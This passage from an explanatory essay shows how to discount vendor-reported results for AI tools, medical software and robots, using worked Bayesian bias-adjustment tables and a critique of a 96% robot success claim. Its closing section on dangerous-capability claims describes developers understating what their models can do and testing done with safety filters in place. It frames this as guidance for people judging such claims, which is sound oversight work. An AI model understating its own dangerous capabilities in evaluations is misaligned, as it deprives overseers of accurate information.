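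The seven questions also apply to benchmark scores, trials of coding tools and robots, although none of the three documents was written for these. The reader has to look for the answers in footnotes, appendices and system cards.

### From a reported effect to a believable one

The calculation rests on a simple model:

reported result = true effect + bias + chance error.

The standard error in a paper covers only chance error, not bias. Turner and colleagues divide bias into two parts by imagining a perfect version of each study, with the same people, product and outcome but no mistakes. Differences between the actual study and the perfect one are internal biases, such as dropping pupils who gave up. Differences between the perfect study and the target question are external biases, such as testing on younger patients than the buyer treats, and these arise even when the vendor has no wish to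 flatter its product.

Suppose a company reports that its tool raises doctors' scores on a test of diagnosis by an effect size of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.15, which is about the standard error a trial with 90 doctors in each group would give. The reader knows of no independent trial of this tool, but trials of similar tools suggest an effect of about 0.10, give or take 0.10. This expectation, formed before seeing the company's result, is the reader's prior.

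| Step | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The company's result | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Divide both by a developer effect of 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Add an uncertainty of 0.08 about the bias | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Combine with a prior of 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the two uncertainties combine as √(0.09² + 0.08²) = 0.12. In the fourth row, the formula for updating beliefs gives the company's result a weight k of 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.12²), or about 0.41. The estimate moves 41% of the way from 0.10 to 0.24, to 0.16. The new standard error is 0.10 × √(1 − 0.41), or about 0.08. The tool probably helps a little, and the 95% range runs from almost zero to about 0.31.

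The 1.7 comes from teaching programmes and is only a rough guide to AI tools, so the third row adds uncertainty. To set the amount, Turner and colleagues ask assessors for a range they think is twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. The 0.08 corresponds to two-to-one odds that the right divisor lies between about 1.3 and 2.6. Assessors should choose the range before they see the result, if they can, because people who dislike a result will find reasons to distrust the study.

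It is worth changing the assumptions to see which ones matter:

| Assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| No vendor discount at all | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
| Developer effect of 2.5 instead of 1.7 | 0.13 ± 0.07 |
| Much vaguer prior, 0.10 ± 0.30 | 0.22 ± 0.11 |
| Trial 25 times as large, same discount | 0.18 ± 0.06 |
| Trial 25 times as large, no vendor discount | 0.38 ± 0.03 |

In the small trial, most of the fall from 0.40 comes from the prior, so the assumed size of the vendor's bias hardly matters. In the large trial, the discount for that bias halves the estimate. A reader with a large vendor trial should therefore focus on finding out how well the company ran it. If the company preregistered the trial, used a strong comparator and reported every endpoint, a developer effect of 1.7 is probably too high.

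### Bias that adds and bias that multiplies

Dividing by 1.7 assumes that the bias grows with the true effect, so a useless product would show no benefit even in the vendor's own study. Turner and colleagues call this a proportional bias. Their example is a drug trial that used a different dose from the one under consideration. Other biases are additive: they raise the result by the same amount whether or not the product works. Recruiting the two groups from different populations or dropping struggling pupils from only one group creates this kind of bias.

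If the reader thinks the company's bias is mostly additive, the second step is to subtract 0.16 from 0.40. This also gives 0.24, but the standard error stays at 0.15 instead of shrinking to 0.09, and the final estimate is 0.14 ± 0.09. The choice of method makes little difference here, but it matters more when the reader wants to know whether the product works at all, because only an additive bias can make a useless product look helpful.

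Turner and colleagues tried their method on eight studies of an injection given to some pregnant women to prevent a dangerous immune reaction. Only one study was a randomised trial, and most compared treated women with women from earlier years. The authors themselves served as the four assessors and estimated each bias in each study separately. The combined odds ratio was 0.28 (interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment for these biases and 0.25 (interval 0.11 to 0.56) after it.

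The adjustment made the injection look slightly better, because some of the biases had hidden part of its benefit. The uncertainty changed more, with the variance of the estimate almost tripling. The largest study lost the most precision, as the large vendor trial does in the table. The four assessors' separate judgements gave results ranging only from 0.25 to 0.31. This is reassuring, but the four designed the method together and may well think alike.

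The full method took each assessor about two hours per study, and filling in the checklist took one person at least three more. A government agency can spend that long on an expensive decision, but a school choosing a reading programme will have to use the four-row table. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a quicker method by Spiegelhalter and Best, which weights studies by design alone: 1 for a randomised trial, 0.5 for a study based on a registry and 0.2 for a series of cases. It suits vendors' studies badly, because a vendor's randomised trial would keep its full weight, and a lower weight makes a study count for less but doesn't correct a figure that is too high.

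### Counting the same bias twice

The 1.7 is an average over everything that separates developers' studies from independent ones, probably including self-made tests and unpublished failures. A reader who notices that the company wrote its own test of diagnosis, and recalls that such tests roughly double effect sizes, might divide by 2 as well as by 1.7. That reduces the 0.40 to 0.12, but part of the reduction corrects for the same fault twice. The reader can either start from 1.7 and adjust it for whatever makes this study better or worse than a typical vendor's, or start from no discount and add one for each fault.

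Turner and colleagues had a version of this problem when they treated the dose and the timing of the injection as two separate biases. They later concluded that it would have been better to treat them as one. Adding overlapping biases as if they were independent also gives the wrong uncertainty.

A reader can also correct for the same bias twice through the prior. If the reader expects only 0.10 because "vendors always exaggerate", the prior already includes the vendor discount. Combining a noisy result with a prior pulls the result down, so a reader who also applies Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio corrects twice for the small sample. A prior should come from independent trials of similar products.

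The opposite mistake is to treat several studies from one vendor as independent confirmations. Ten trials like the company's would cut the chance error, after division, from 0.09 to about 0.03. But if all ten share the same bias, the 0.08 uncertainty about that bias remains, so the combined standard error is still about 0.085.

### Why one fixed discount fails

The gaps between Epic's reported AUROCs and those found by outsiders ranged from almost nothing to 0.15. For the five models with a single published figure and an outside one, the gaps averaged about 0.07 and varied by about 0.07 around that average. A buyer who subtracted 0.07 from each reported figure would have estimated 0.83 for the intensive care model, when outsiders found 0.89, and 0.70 for the missed-appointments model, when outsiders found 0.62. For another model of this kind with a reported AUROC of 0.80, a fair estimate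 without other evidence is therefore 0.73 ± 0.07. That range is too wide to choose between two products, which makes a local test valuable.

Ratios like 1.7 apply only to effect sizes. Dividing an AUROC of 0.80 by 1.7 gives 0.47, which is worse than guessing, and dividing a 90% success rate by 1.7 gives 53%, which is meaningless.

### A live claim: the robot that is right 96% of the time

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Its best-known figure comes from a test with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the robot picked loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, succeeding 96% of the time.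 DeepMind calls the project a proof of concept.

The test took place in working factories, unlike most robot demonstrations. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. DeepMind needed the number of trials to calculate its 96% success rate, so it could easily have given it. The 95% confidence interval would be about 87% to 99% if the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, but about 95% to 97% if it succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

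The coverage also doesn't define a success. If a success is one correctly placed bracket, and a container needs ten, the robot fills only about 66% of containers without a mistake, assuming that mistakes happen at random. If a success is one full container, the robot places about 99.6% of its brackets correctly. A factory manager would want to know which definition applies, whether a bracket picked up on the second try counts, how often a person had to step in, and whether the failures were dropped brackets, which somebody will notice, or wrong ones, which may end up in a car.

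Nobody has published a figure for human workers or conventional machines on the same job. In the laboratory, DeepMind compared the new model with an older one. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, lists some of the results. Picking up pastries with tongs went from 5% to 100%, folding trousers from 0% to 40%, and sweeping litter into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. But DeepMind's own charts from July showed 32% for the previous model on a dustpan task with the same type of robot, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The two tests may have used different set-ups or different older models, but a reader can't tell how much of the gain comes from the choice of baseline.

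Speed is also an open question. In July, Parada (2026) acknowledged in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the robots still had to get faster. DeepMind reports that the new model is 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor, but that comparison doesn't show whether it can keep up with a production line.

None of the three companies is neutral. heise online's *Humanoid robots* reports that Mercedes-Benz agreed to invest in Apptronik after about a year of trials, and Sacra, an investment research firm, lists Google and Mercedes-Benz among the lead investors in Apptronik's February 2026 funding round. Mercedes-Benz, whose factory hosted the test, therefore gains if the robot sells. Blanco (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, found no independent measurement or public protocol for the trial.

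According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model and that its performance dropped little when it moved to the real line. If so, the 96% is the result for a model tuned for this job, and a buyer should ask who does the tuning and what it costs.

A fair reading is that Apollo 2 can now do this sorting job in a real factory most of the time. That is rapid progress, given that the previous model scored 32% to 92% on the hand tasks that Humanoid.guide lists from July. The figure is a poor guide to other jobs, since the new model's laboratory scores run from 40% to 100%, and it isn't yet evidence that the robot saves money.

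### Buyers

A buyer can replace most of these estimates with measurements. For software that scores records, the best first step is to run it silently on local data, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model.

The length of the silent run depends on how common the condition is. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with a clot, will see about 100 clots in three months. If the tool flags 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to tell a good tool from a poor one. A small clinic that sees ten clots a year should pool its results with other clinics. The buyer should write down beforehand which result would lead to a purchase, because a hospital that has already announced a new system can change the endpoint to favor the tool as easily as a vendor can.

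If the accuracy is good enough, the hospital can then test whether the alarms help by showing them for a randomly chosen half of its patients for a few months and comparing what happens to the two groups.

Buyers of language models can test the models themselves in an afternoon. They can take 200 of their own invoices or letters, run each document through every model several times, and have the answers marked by someone who doesn't know which model produced them. They should keep the test cases private, or the vendor may tune its next version to them.

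The contract should put some of the risk on the vendor, which has little reason to refuse if it believes its own figures. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots into its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed. A hospital could likewise pay in full only if the tool reaches an agreed sensitivity on the hospital's own patients, and require notice of each new version so that it can repeat the test.

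### Regulators

A regulator can change which studies exist and which ones the public sees, and three requirements would achieve most of this. The company would have to register any study it intends to use for an approval or an advertisement, naming the version, the comparator and the main endpoint before the study starts. It would also have to give qualified outside testers access to the product, and publish the study's results by a fixed date, whatever they are.

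The registration rule should cover only the test that confirms a result, not the product development that comes before it.

Access for testers is of little use if the company can veto their conclusions or withdraw its permission. A regulator could limit the company's review to trade secrets and security details, set a deadline for that review, and cancel licence terms that forbid customers to publish test results. Such terms kept Google from publishing the details of its comparison with commercial chip-design tools.

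One risk of these rules is that companies will test less, because a firm that runs no study has no bad result to publish. The duty to publish therefore works only if companies must also have evidence, at least for products that can hurt people. For a small company with a harmless product, an honest description of an unregistered test is probably enough.

### Officials judging claims of dangerous capability

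When a developer announces that its model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, an official should estimate how likely the claim is to be true in the same way as for any other product. But how likely the claim must be before the official acts on it is different.

Suppose preparing for a capability that doesn't exist does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring one that does exist does 20. Preparing is the better choice whenever the probability that the claim is true exceeds 1 / (1 + 20), or about 5%. An official who thinks the developer is probably exaggerating, and gives the claim a 30% chance of being true, should still prepare. If needless preparation also does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%, and the same official should wait for better evidence.

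Steps that are easy to take and reverse therefore come first. Officials can ask for access to the model, have government testers try it within weeks, and tell operators of important systems to repair known weaknesses, which is useful even if the claim is false. More disruptive steps, such as banning a model, can wait for the test results unless the delay would be dangerous.

A low threshold also gives developers some power over policy. A company may frighten officials because the announcement is good advertising or because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. Frequent false alarms would make officials slower to react to a real one. Governments could discourage bluffing by requiring any developer that claims a dangerous capability to let government testers examine it. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit weaknesses held up under outside review, so officials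 who had dismissed them as marketing would have been wrong.

A vendor has an incentive to understate its model's dangerous abilities, because a finding that the model cannot do something dangerous keeps the product on the market. Discounting such a finding means assuming that the model is more capable than the vendor reports. Failed attempts are also weak evidence. If testers try an attack 20 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, and an attacker with that rate who can try 100 times will almost certainly succeed. The most important questions for an official to ask are how many times and for how long the testers tried, which tools they used, and whether they had the version without safety filters.
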